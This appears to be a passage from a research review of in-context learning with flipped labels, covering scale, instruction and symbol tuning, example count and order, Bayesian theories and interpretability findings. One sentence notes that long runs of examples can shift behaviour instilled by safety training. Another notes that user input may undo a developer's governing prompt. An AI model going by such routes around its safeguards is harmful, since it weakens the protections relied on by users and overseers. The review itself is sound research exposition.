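| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 0.53 |
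| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | 93.1% | 63.0% | 0.35 |

Most of these models ended near guessing level or still leaned towards their priors. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, which gave the flipped answer 62.6% of the time. This partial override contradicts the subtitle. The model's accuracy was still falling quickly when the experiment ended, from 66.4% with four flipped examples to 37.4% with eight. Wei's team used four times as many examples, so a model that did not override its priors in this study might only have needed more examples.

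Size explains little of the variation here. In the Gemma family, the 4-billion-weight model moved less than the 1-billion-weight one, and the largest moved only slightly more than the smallest. Krishna Kumar also saw no sign that larger models in this range overcome their priors. But the range covers only 1 to 12 billion weights, so a change could still appear at 60 or 500 billion.

It is hard to tell whether Mistral-7B-Instruct's result on IMDB, a second film-review dataset, is another override. Its accuracy dropped to 37.0% with eight flipped examples, but its accuracy with correct labels also dropped, from 93.2% with two examples to 76.0% with eight. The software removed text from the beginning of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Eight IMDB reviews could easily exceed that limit, in which case the model would not have seen the instruction or the earliest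 examples.

Even where accuracy fell to about 50%, the model may not have been learning the mapping. Small models can simply copy a label, as they did when every example in Liu's prompts was labelled "cat", and prompts where most of the labels are the same have a similar effect. Qwen3-8B correctly identified 86% of descriptions of dogs after a balanced mix of "dog" and "cat" labels, but only 42% when seven of the eight examples were labelled "cat". It was the largest of the six models tested, which ranged from 0.8 to 8 billion weights, and it also lost the most accuracy when every label was "cat".

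Krishna Kumar drew examples at random, and in a random draw of eight from balanced data, six or more will share a label about 29% of the time. This imbalance can't explain the whole fall in accuracy, because the correctly labelled prompts were just as imbalanced and accuracy with them mostly stayed above 90% on short reviews. But once flipped examples have weakened the prior, the model may answer with whichever label is more frequent in the prompt. Its accuracy could then fall from 90% to 50% without the model learning which reviews get which label.

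### A conflicting result at one billion weights

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* seems to show the opposite of Krishna Kumar's result. The paper reports that seven models with only 1 to 1.5 billion weights all learned flipped tasks. Three were transformers, the standard design for language models, in which each position in a text can draw directly on earlier ones. Two were state-space models, which process a text in order and carry forward a compressed summary, and two were hybrids of these designs.

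The researchers used 16 classification datasets and between 4 and 32 examples. They mapped each correct label to one of the wrong ones, in both the examples and the test set. They measured macro-F1, out of 100, which scores how reliably the model finds and assigns each label, then averages those scores so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Because the test labels were flipped too, a higher score means closer agreement with the flipped mapping.

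| Model | Original labels, no examples | Original labels, 32 examples | Flipped labels, no examples | Flipped labels, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (transformer) | 27.7 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B (transformer) | 28.7 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (transformer) | 33.8 | 49.3 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Hymba-1.5B (hybrid) | 32.9 | 39.8 | 34.6 | 42.9 |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 34.5 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
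| Mamba-1.4B (state-space) | 34.6 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
| Mamba2-1.3B (state-space) | 34.1 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 41.3 |

Every model improved on the flipped labels with more examples. But even without examples, six of the seven models already agreed better with the flipped labels than with the original ones. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 38.5 on the flipped version and 27.7 on the original. On average, then, these models had no useful prior for the examples to override.

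The low scores also make the improvement hard to interpret. On a balanced task with two labels, giving the same answer every time yields a macro-F1 of 33, and guessing at random yields about 50. Some of the datasets have more than two labels, which lowers the score from guessing. Even so, a rise from 38.5 to 46.5 could come largely from the model using all the labels instead of repeating one answer. The researchers compared each score with the same model's score without examples, so by "learning" they mean that the score improved, not necessarily that the model did the task well.

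The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Krishna Kumar | *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, 1 to 12 billion weights, six of them instruction-tuned | Seven, 1 to 1.5 billion weights, none instruction-tuned |
| Tasks | Eight, including three on sentiment and topic with strong priors | Sixteen, mostly entailment, paraphrase, stance and hate speech |
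| Examples | Up to 8 | Up to 32 |
| Answer | First word the model writes, dropped if it matches no label | Most probable of the permitted labels |
| Score | Accuracy against the original labels | Macro-F1 against the flipped labels |
| Standard for success | A complete and accurate reversal | Any gain over the score without examples |

The instruction in Krishna Kumar's prompts probably matters as well. When Wei and colleagues used neutral labels in a template that named the task, such as "Review" followed by "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model got worse on all three datasets they tried, while code-davinci-002 hardly changed. Naming the task seems to make small models rely more on their priors.

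The studies differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict each other. A model with 1 billion weights can improve by eight points on flipped labels and still do little better than guessing. Neither study shows a small model reliably reversing a strong prior, though Llama-3.1-8B comes closest. Settling whether size itself matters would require testing several sizes from one modern model family, without instruction tuning, on tasks all the models can do, with at least 32 balanced examples.

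### Where the published tests stop

Nobody seems to have published a test with flipped text labels on the frontier models of 2025 and 2026, or on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The large models in Wei's experiment date from 2022, and the recent experiments on small models only go up to 12 billion parameters.

Two other recent papers include a flipped-label test as a side experiment, though neither test was designed to compare model sizes. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model reads a series of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, a model that saw examples only in its prompt did very badly, while models fine-tuned on such examples did much better. The difficulty therefore also appears on a task that requires reasoning and has no value-laden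 labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model could learn flipped labels for financial news, but needed far more examples than it needed to adopt a persona.

The closest recent evidence on size comes from models that take images as well as text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on altered pictures, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, a model often answers "2" because peacocks normally have two. The researchers then added up to 32 example pictures with correct answers to the prompt, some altered and some ordinary. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on altered pictures changed when Qwen3-VL models saw 16 examples instead of none.

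| Task | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour of an animal | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction an object faces | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Position of one object relative to another | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

The two larger models gained much more than the two smaller ones on every task. Across all five tasks, the largest model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures but only 2.9 on ordinary ones, so it learned more from the examples than the answer format. Some of the gain on the direction task may arise because the examples also show that "up" and "down" are common answers. All the altered pictures in that task show objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones do. The tasks on legs, colours and shapes have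 less of this problem, and the larger models gained more there too.

This test is easier than a flipped-label test in an important way. The examples in Wang and colleagues' prompts encourage the model to report what the picture shows, so the picture and the examples both count against the prior. With a flipped film review, the text supports the prior and only the examples oppose it. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in their main experiments. The results therefore support the idea that larger models make better use of examples against an expectation, but they don't show that a larger model will more readily label a positive review "negative".

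The trend in PaLM may not hold for current models, which differ from PaLM in training as well as in size. The 2022 models already show how much training can matter. PaLM overrode its priors, but its instruction-tuned versions did not. Yet text-davinci-002, which was also instruction-tuned, reached a flip share of 0.84.

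## What do further training and more examples change?

The result for text-davinci-002 is weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning, because nobody outside OpenAI could test the same model without the tuning. The untuned model might have flipped even more of its answers. For this reason, Wei and colleagues left the OpenAI models out of their comparison and used PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which differ only in the tuning.

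### Why tuning helps with "foo" and hurts with "negative"

With neutral labels, the instruction-tuned models did better than the untuned ones, and the smallest model gained the most. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 percentage points and almost matched PaLM-62B. With flipped labels, the tuned models were worse at following the examples. Their accuracy against the original labels never fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell to 31%.

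These results are compatible because the flipped-label test measures a contest between two forces, and the neutral-label test measures only one of them. Let *E* be how strongly the examples push a model towards the mapping they show, and *P* how strongly the familiar meanings of the label words push it the other way, both in log odds. With σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), the probability that the model follows the examples is

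σ(*E*) with neutral labels, and σ(*E* − *P*) with flipped labels.

Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning strengthens both the learning of mappings and the use of priors, but strengthens the use of priors more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose tuning raises *E* from 1 to 1.5 and *P* from 0.5 to 2. The model then follows neutral labels 82% of the time instead of 73%, but flipped labels 38% of the time instead of 62%.

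*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* suggests that instruction tuning doesn't force a model to rely on the examples in its prompt. The tuning tasks come with instructions and meaningful labels, so the model can usually work out the answer without looking at the examples.

### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

Krishna Kumar tested Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning, which gives a second matched pair. For the five two-label tasks, the table shows accuracy against the original labels after eight examples and the flip share that accuracy implies.

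| Task | Untuned: correct → flipped | Flip share | Tuned: correct → flipped | Flip share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.9% → 37.4% | 0.65 | 92.5% → 47.4% | 0.53 |
| Long film reviews | 92.2% → 41.1% | 0.61 | 93.7% → 48.4% | 0.52 |
| Hate speech | 75.2% → 34.6% | 0.81 | 66.8% → 53.7% | 0.39 |
| Duplicate questions | 77.3% → 60.1% | 0.32 | 78.4% → 71.6% | 0.12 |
| Paraphrase | 71.1% → 54.4% | 0.40 | 64.6% → 44.7% | 0.68 |

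The untuned model moved further on every task except paraphrase, four of the five. The tuned model did poorly on paraphrase and hate speech even with correct examples, so its flip shares for those two tasks are unreliable. The film reviews give the most reliable comparison, and the difference there is modest.

The Falcon models in the study by Kossen and colleagues show a similar tendency on film reviews. Random labels reduced the log likelihood of the right answer by 0.34 for Falcon-40B but only 0.25 for its instruction-tuned version. Flipped labels raised uncertainty by 0.39 for Falcon-40B and 0.48 for the tuned version. A model that relies more on its prior should show both effects. On news topics, however, flipped labels raised uncertainty less for the tuned version of the smaller Falcon model than for the untuned one.

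Model size still matters after tuning. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeats the flipped-label experiment on the original and tuned chat versions of several open model families. It used 16 examples and 1,000 test prompts per dataset, ten times as many test prompts as Wei's team used. Flipped labels affected larger models more than smaller ones in both versions.

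Prompt format complicates all these comparisons, because it may change how responsive a tuned model looks to examples even when the labels stay the same. Tuned models normally receive text marked up as a conversation. When Liu instead gave two of them plain prompts in which every example had the same wrong label, accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced labels. Conversation markup cut the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed the pattern for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

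In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) allowed for this by trying three prompt formats on each tuned model and keeping the best result. They didn't flip any labels. They collected more than 90 tasks that a model can't answer from general knowledge, such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier answers. They then compared tuned and untuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. On these tasks, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and skill, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

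Tuning harmed the model's probability estimates much more than its accuracy. When Gemma 3 predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, tuning cut its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical probability it gave to the real answer fell from about 22% to about 2%. The tuned model was far more certain than before when it was wrong.

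This matters for normative tasks, since many of the 90 tasks concern opinions and preferences. Others, such as drawing from random number distributions, involve no value judgments. In all of them, several answers are reasonable until the examples narrow them down. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning creates priors too strong for examples to shift, or that it trains models too heavily on questions with one right answer. They did not test these explanations.

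### Training on labels that mean nothing

If instruction tuning lets models ignore examples, training them on tasks they can't solve without the examples might reverse this. In symbol tuning, researchers fine-tune a model on ordinary classification tasks, but remove the instructions and replace each label with an arbitrary symbol. A film review might be labeled "foo", a four-digit number or an unrelated English word. The model can find the right answer only by working out from the examples what each symbol stands for.

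*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* applied symbol tuning to Flan-PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, plus a second 62-billion-parameter model with longer pretraining. The training data came from 22 datasets. Each prompt had 2 to 10 examples per label, and the labels were replaced with symbols from a set of about 30,000. None of the training data contained flipped labels.

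The researchers then tested the models on flipped labels in six datasets that neither stage of tuning had used, with four examples per label. A higher score here means more agreement with the flipped labels. As a control, they gave the original models the same amount of extra instruction tuning instead.

| Model | Before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, 8 billion | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
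| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion, longer pretraining | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

Before symbol tuning, the largest model still gave the original label 79% of the time. Afterwards, it was close to chance. In the control, more training of the old kind changed almost nothing, so the kind of training made the difference.

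The paper describes this as restoring an ability that instruction tuning had removed, and the symbol-tuned models did match or beat the original PaLM models on average. But their average scores, as the researchers note, are not significantly better than guessing, so they mostly show that the priors were neutralised, not overridden. The models clearly overrode their priors only on some datasets, including the one on subjective and objective sentences, which was also unusually easy to flip in experiments by Wei's and Kossen's teams.

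Training without flipped labels may help a model follow them because it teaches the model to set aside a word's usual meaning. English words worked best as symbols at every model size tested. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model with numbers as the only symbols, its score on flipped labels rose to just 33.3%, and random strings of characters raised it to 34.3%. A model that learns to use "apple" as the name of an unrelated category has to ignore what the word normally means, and it apparently needs the same skill to label a bad review "positive". Numbers give it less practice at this because they have little meaning to ignore.

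After symbol tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 7 points lower on prompts with meaningful, correct labels, perhaps because it had stopped using the meaning of labels even where it would have helped. The larger models gained 1 to 4 points in the same conditions. When symbol data was mixed with ordinary instruction data, a share of only 16% symbol data brought most of the improvement on neutral labels, but scores on flipped labels kept rising as that share increased.

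Sorensen and colleagues tried a different remedy called spectrum tuning, which starts from the untuned model and replaces the usual instruction tuning. Each training text describes a task and then gives many examples from a single source, often one person, in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. On tasks from sources not used in training, accuracy matched the untuned model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2. Spectrum tuning therefore mostly avoided the loss that instruction tuning causes, but it didn't make models much more accurate than they were before.

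Neither method trains the model on the mapping it will need. A user who knows that mapping in advance can fine-tune the model on it directly. For the route-following task with "yes" and "no" swapped, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* reports that the model did best when it was trained on flipped examples and also saw some in its prompt.

### Do more examples eventually win?

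Adding examples to the prompt is simpler than retraining a model. Kossen's team found that the benefit levelled off before the prompt was full for 2023 models, and concluded that more examples would not remove the remaining uncertainty. Later models accept far longer prompts, so researchers can now test this prediction with hundreds of examples.

Agarwal and colleagues devised a flipped-label test for many-shot prompts in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Liu later cited the paper as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cited it as evidence that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples. Both could be right if the outcome depends on model size.

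*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* later replicated the test on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after the experimenters have rotated the three labels. In Krishna Kumar's study, eight examples had only neutralised this model's priors. In the replication, which used many more examples, the model adopted the rotated labels. The two studies used different texts and prompts, so the number of examples may not explain the whole difference.

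The replication also shows why tests with few examples can mislead. As the number of examples grew, the probability of the rotated label followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. A mathematical model with this shape predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.96. A researcher who stops during the slow rise will see little response, and one who stops during the steep rise will see a partial override that a few more examples would have completed.

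Krishna Kumar's experiment seems to have stopped while accuracy was still falling steeply. The tuned Llama model's accuracy on short film reviews fell 21 points between four flipped examples and eight, more than in either of the earlier doublings. Gemma-3-4B lost only about 5 points between one example and eight, and one can't tell from these numbers whether more examples would have produced a similar steep drop or left its accuracy about the same.

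None of this refutes the levelling-off that Kossen's team saw, which concerned confidence more than answers. An S-shaped curve also levels off, possibly at a different height from the curve for correct labels. The best evidence that a model can become fully confident against its prior comes from experiments with pictures by Wang and colleagues. At first, the models gave some correct answers a probability near zero when those answers conflicted with world knowledge, such as the number of legs on an altered animal. With 16 examples, that probability rose substantially, and for the colours of animals it came close to 1. Probabilities on ordinary pictures hardly changed. However, the pictures themselves also supported the new answers, so the models were not relying on the examples alone.

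Adding even more examples can still help when the labels are correct. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that performance on many tasks with a large number of possible labels kept improving up to thousands of examples. They also found that the improvement did not come from processing the examples together. A longer list may help because it is more likely to contain an example resembling the new input.

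More examples would matter more for moving a boundary than for flipping labels. If one comment in ten is contested, a random draw of four examples has about a 66% chance of missing every contested comment, and a draw of 40 has about a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰). Extra clear cases add little, since the user's standard and the model's prior already agree on them. None of these studies measured how many contested examples it takes to move a boundary.

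Each example can also carry more information. In chain-of-thought prompting, every example includes the reasoning that leads to its answer, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-weight model did flip its labels with this kind of prompting on tasks with a fixed set of answers. In one task, which involves keeping track of a coin, the researchers replaced "flipped" with "not flipped" in the examples' reasoning. Such examples override priors more easily than bare labels do, because they show the model each step towards the unusual answer. They can also teach the model to reason badly. On date calculations and school mathematics, 40 examples with faulty reasoning cut accuracy by half.

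Very long runs of examples can shift behaviour instilled by safety training too, so the effect is not limited to the meanings of labels.

### Later examples count for more

In the cases so far, all the examples in a prompt have followed one mapping. A prompt may contain two, for instance when someone adds corrected examples but leaves the old ones in above them. If models weighed all examples equally, only the number of examples for each mapping would matter.

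Kossen and colleagues tested this by changing the mapping partway through. In one version, the model saw *N* examples with ordinary labels and then *N* with flipped labels. Another version reversed that order, and a third alternated between the two mappings. In every version, the model had seen equal evidence for both mappings after 2*N* examples. They ran the test only with models and tasks where flipped labels alone had worked well, since otherwise a failure to switch would have been hard to interpret.

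The order of the examples made a clear difference in almost every case, with models leaning towards whichever label mapping they had seen last, flipped or ordinary. Predictions began to change immediately after the switch. A prior that seems overridden can therefore return after a run of ordinary examples, and an experiment that mixes correct and flipped labels may give different results depending on which come last.

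Liu reports a far more extreme effect. With seven examples labelled "cat" and one correct example labelled "dog", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 0% when the "dog" example came first and 100% when it came last. Liu recommends ending a prompt with one correct example whose label differs from the others. But this test used only descriptions of dogs, so a model that repeated the last label would also score 100%. The result shows that the last label has great influence, but it is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the last example. If the model was only copying the label, Liu's fix would replace a bias towards "cat" with a bias towards "dog". The experiment by Kossen's team doesn't have this weakness, because both labels appeared under both mappings.

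Long prompts may reduce some of these effects. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling the examples mattered less in long prompts than in short ones, although grouping them by label still hurt performance. However, their examples all followed one mapping, and later examples might still have more influence when examples conflict.

Based on their results, Kossen's team also warned that text a developer puts at the start of a prompt to govern a model's behaviour may not overcome what the model learned in pretraining, and that a user's later input may easily undo any effect the text does have.

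### Telling the model about the flip

Kossen and colleagues tried three instructions before the examples with flipped labels. One stated the new mapping ("negative means positive and positive means negative"), one told the model to ignore all prior knowledge, and one told it to flip the meaning of every answer.

The first and third announcements helped most, but only when there were few examples. On film reviews, where the announcements worked best, they gave LLaMa-65B and Falcon-40B an early advantage. Performance then sometimes dipped as examples were added, which the researchers thought might mean that the model was making less use of the announcement. With many examples, the announcements made no difference, and performance levelled off below what the models achieved with ordinary labels. The announcements had surprisingly little effect on LLaMa-2-70B at any point.

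Dozens of consistent examples already reveal the mapping, which would explain why the advantage disappears. If the remaining gap came from uncertainty about which mapping applied, stating the mapping plainly should have helped close it. It didn't, which suggests that the familiar meanings still influenced the models after they had identified the new mapping. The models may instead have been bad at following instructions, especially instructions given many examples earlier. LLaMa-65B and Falcon-40B had no instruction tuning, and the study included no models tuned on human preferences, as most chat models now are.

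Instruction tuning makes a model less willing to follow flipped examples that come without explanation, but it should also make the model better at following an explicit statement that the labels are flipped. Kossen and colleagues expected that more capable models might reverse all their answers when instructed to, without any examples, and were unsure whether adding examples would then improve the result further.

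## Why do examples sometimes win and sometimes lose?

A model follows flipped labels when the influence of the examples, *E*, is stronger than the influence of the prior, *P*. In one well-known theory of in-context learning, each example is evidence about which task the prompt contains, and the prior is the probability of each task before the model sees any examples.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a document usually keeps to one pattern. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer this hidden pattern, which the paper calls a concept. The model can infer the concept behind a prompt's examples in the same way. If the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian"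 and ends with "Marie Curie was", the model can answer "Polish".

The probability of an answer is then a weighted sum over all the concepts the model has learned:

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | concept, prompt) × *p*(concept | prompt).

This is Bayesian inference. Each concept starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the concept predicts the examples. With enough examples, one concept gets nearly all the probability.

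### How many examples a flip should take

Suppose that, before any examples, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that "hateful" has its ordinary meaning rather than the flipped one, and that the model treats each label as 90% likely to fit the true task. The label "not hateful" on a hateful comment then has a probability of 0.9 under the flipped task and 0.1 under the ordinary one, so each such example multiplies the odds in favour of the flip by 9. Four examples bring those odds to 6,561 to 10,000, just short of even, and a fifth brings them to about 6 to 1.

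If the model treats labels as only 60% reliable, each example multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the flip needs 23 examples. In general, for reliability *r* and *n* examples,

odds on the flip = prior odds × (*r* / (1 − *r*))ⁿ.

In logarithms, *E* is *n* × log(*r* / (1 − *r*)), and *P* is the log of the prior odds against the flip.

| Reliability of labels | Each example multiplies the odds by | Examples needed from 1 to 10,000 | Examples needed from 1 to 100 |
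|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 75% | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 23 | 12 |

Noisy labels slow an override even when the prior is no stronger. Prior odds of 1 to 100 take 12 examples to overcome if the labels are 60% reliable, while odds of 1 to 10,000 take only five if the labels are 90% reliable. If hate speech needed more flipped examples than film reviews, the cause could be a stronger prior or a history of inconsistent labelling, for example from pooling annotators who disagree. Neutral labels can help separate the two causes, because inconsistent labelling would slow learning with neutral labels too, while a strong prior would slow it only with flipped ones.

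These numbers apply when every example in the prompt follows the flipped mapping and the model only allows for errors. If 40% of the labels follow the ordinary mapping, each cancels out a flipped one, so it takes about 115 examples to reach a surplus of 23 flipped labels.

The theory also explains why random labels had little effect in early experiments. About half of the labels favour each mapping, so the odds barely change, while the comments still show what kind of task it is. Xie and colleagues proved that longer examples reduce errors, partly because the inputs also carry information about the concept.

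### A task the model has never seen

The proof rests on strong assumptions. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate words by stepping between unobserved states, and the language model must have learned that mixture perfectly. Each example must provide more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural transitions between examples. The concept in the prompt must also occur in the training text.

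The last assumption matters most for flipped labels. A task with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero, no matter how many examples favour it. Xie and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples when the prompt used one of those five concepts, but in-context learning failed when the prompt used a new concept.

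Large language models have adopted flipped labels, so they must have assigned the flipped task a nonzero probability. Perhaps their training text contained enough irony, mistakes and invented codes to give it a small one. Or perhaps a model can combine a distinction it has learned with labels that were never attached to that distinction in training. Xie and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which a model learns meaning and form separately and can then handle new pairings of the two.

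### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

If a model treats labels as 90% reliable, its confidence should settle at 90% after enough examples, whether the labels are correct or flipped. Kossen and colleagues found a lasting gap in confidence between the two cases, which doesn't fit this prediction unless models treat flipped labels as less reliable than correct ones.

Each further example also seems to count for less than the one before. Under the simple theory, every example adds the same amount to the log odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* instead fits the formula

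log odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α),

where *b* is the log of the prior odds, *N* the number of examples, γ the strength of the evidence, and α a discount on later examples. A discount hurts weak evidence most. If α were 0.5, the flip that took five examples at 90% reliability would take 18, and the one that took 23 at 60% would take 516.

A formula with several adjustable numbers can fit many S-shaped curves, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that models work this way. The researchers therefore ran a more demanding test, in which they added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations (activation steering). Under their theory, this should shift the prior odds without changing the effect of the examples. The theory then predicts how many examples the model needs before it switches behaviour at each steering strength. For five personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, the predicted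 and actual switching points correlated at 0.97. Results for rotated sentiment labels were similar. But the formula describes average behaviour better than individual answers, and steering had no clear effect in some models.

Order effects are another problem for a Bayesian account that assumes the order of the examples carries no information. Multiplying the same numbers gives the same result in any order, but real models lean towards the mapping they saw last. Even the small models that Xie and colleagues trained varied in accuracy by 10 to 40 points when the same four examples appeared in different orders. A Bayesian model without that assumption could reasonably favour recent examples if it allowed for the task changing partway through the prompt.

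In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) derived a test from that assumption. They imagine a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have already given results. A model could predict the next patient's outcome straight away, or first invent results for some of the remaining patients before predicting. Averaged over many invented sets, the two predictions should match, because invented patients provide no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A model violates it if adding its own guesses to the context changes its predictions on average.

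The researchers tested six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. With simulated coin tosses, most models passed when they generated half as many tosses as they had seen, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated twice as many tosses as they had seen. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on written records of symptoms and diseases. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian model's would.

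Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, which is well supported as a claim about exact inference. But their data were simple and had no familiar labels to override, and someone classifying a comment asks the model for one answer rather than a long series of invented ones. The coin results over short stretches suggest that the odds calculation could still be a fair approximation in that case.

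Two newer papers also point in different directions, though their findings are compatible. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something close to Bayesian beliefs inside six open models. They gave the models sequences from 40 random processes with hidden states, then used a simple linear formula to estimate an ideal Bayesian observer's probabilities from the models' activations. At the best layer, the estimates matched those probabilities with an *R*² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. A model could hold nearly correct probabilities internally and still give answers that don't follow from them.

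### The familiar answer appears first

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into an answer. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's output to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, compared examples that had correct labels with examples that had flipped labels. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, including two on hate speech, with up to 40 examples for most models. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with both kinds of labels. From a certain depth, around layer 13 or 14 in GPT-J, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with flipped ones.

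The researchers then switched off only the attention heads in the later layers. The table shows average accuracy against the original labels.

| Model | Flipped labels, whole model | Flipped labels, late heads off | Correct labels, whole model | Correct labels, late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

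In GPT-J, this recovered about 10 of the 28 points lost to flipped labels and barely reduced performance with correct ones. The gain was smaller in GPT2-XL, and there was none in GPT-NeoX. So the middle layers do contain some right answers that the later heads turn into wrong ones, but this explains only part of the loss, and much less of it in some models than in others.

Halawi and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible, using a toy task that labeled vegetables "sport". When the model reached a new vegetable, such as "beet", certain late heads drew on the labels of earlier vegetables and raised the probability of "sport". Switching off the five GPT-J heads that did this most, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between correct and flipped examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose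 the five heads using only the toy task, so these heads seem to have the same effect in many tasks.

These heads match inputs to labels rather than just repeating the most common label. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the specific wrong label required by the flipped mapping more often as it saw more examples. With 40 examples, it chose that label twice as often, relative to chance, as with none.

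Halawi and colleagues call this harmful imitation because they count the original label as correct. For a user who wants the new mapping, the same heads override the prior as intended, and the "right answer" in the middle layers is just the familiar one. A further test supports this reading: when the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" as the labels for film reviews, the middle layers no longer did better than chance.

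The heads may matter less when labels are inconsistent. On ETHOS, the hate speech dataset, switching off the five heads widened the gap when half the labels were flipped or all were random. The changes were small, though, and this is only one dataset.

### When every example has the same label

The pattern was more extreme with Liu's prompts containing eight "cat" labels. Accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 12% or less in all six models, compared with 51% to 86% after balanced labels. Accuracy collapsed similarly in three of the models when they chose between positive and negative, hot and cold, or big and small.

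The logit lens again showed the familiar answer in the middle of the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was close to 100% at layers 9 to 11 with both kinds of prompt. By layer 14 it had fallen to 0% with one label, but it also ended at only 49% with balanced labels, so the later layers lowered accuracy considerably even when the examples were balanced. The 100% figure may also be misleading, because the test contained only dogs and a general bias towards "dog" in those layers would produce the same result.

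To find out which parts of the model caused the collapse, Liu used activation patching. The experimenter runs the model twice on the same question, once after balanced examples and once after examples that all say "cat". The experimenter then repeats the "cat" run but replaces some of the model's internal values with those from the balanced run. If the right answer returns, those values carried the information that made the difference.

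In Pythia-1B, replacing values in the attention parts of three of the 16 layers raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% in the balanced run. On average, a set of three layers recovered only 18% of the difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was spread across more layers, and recovering 89% of the difference took five.

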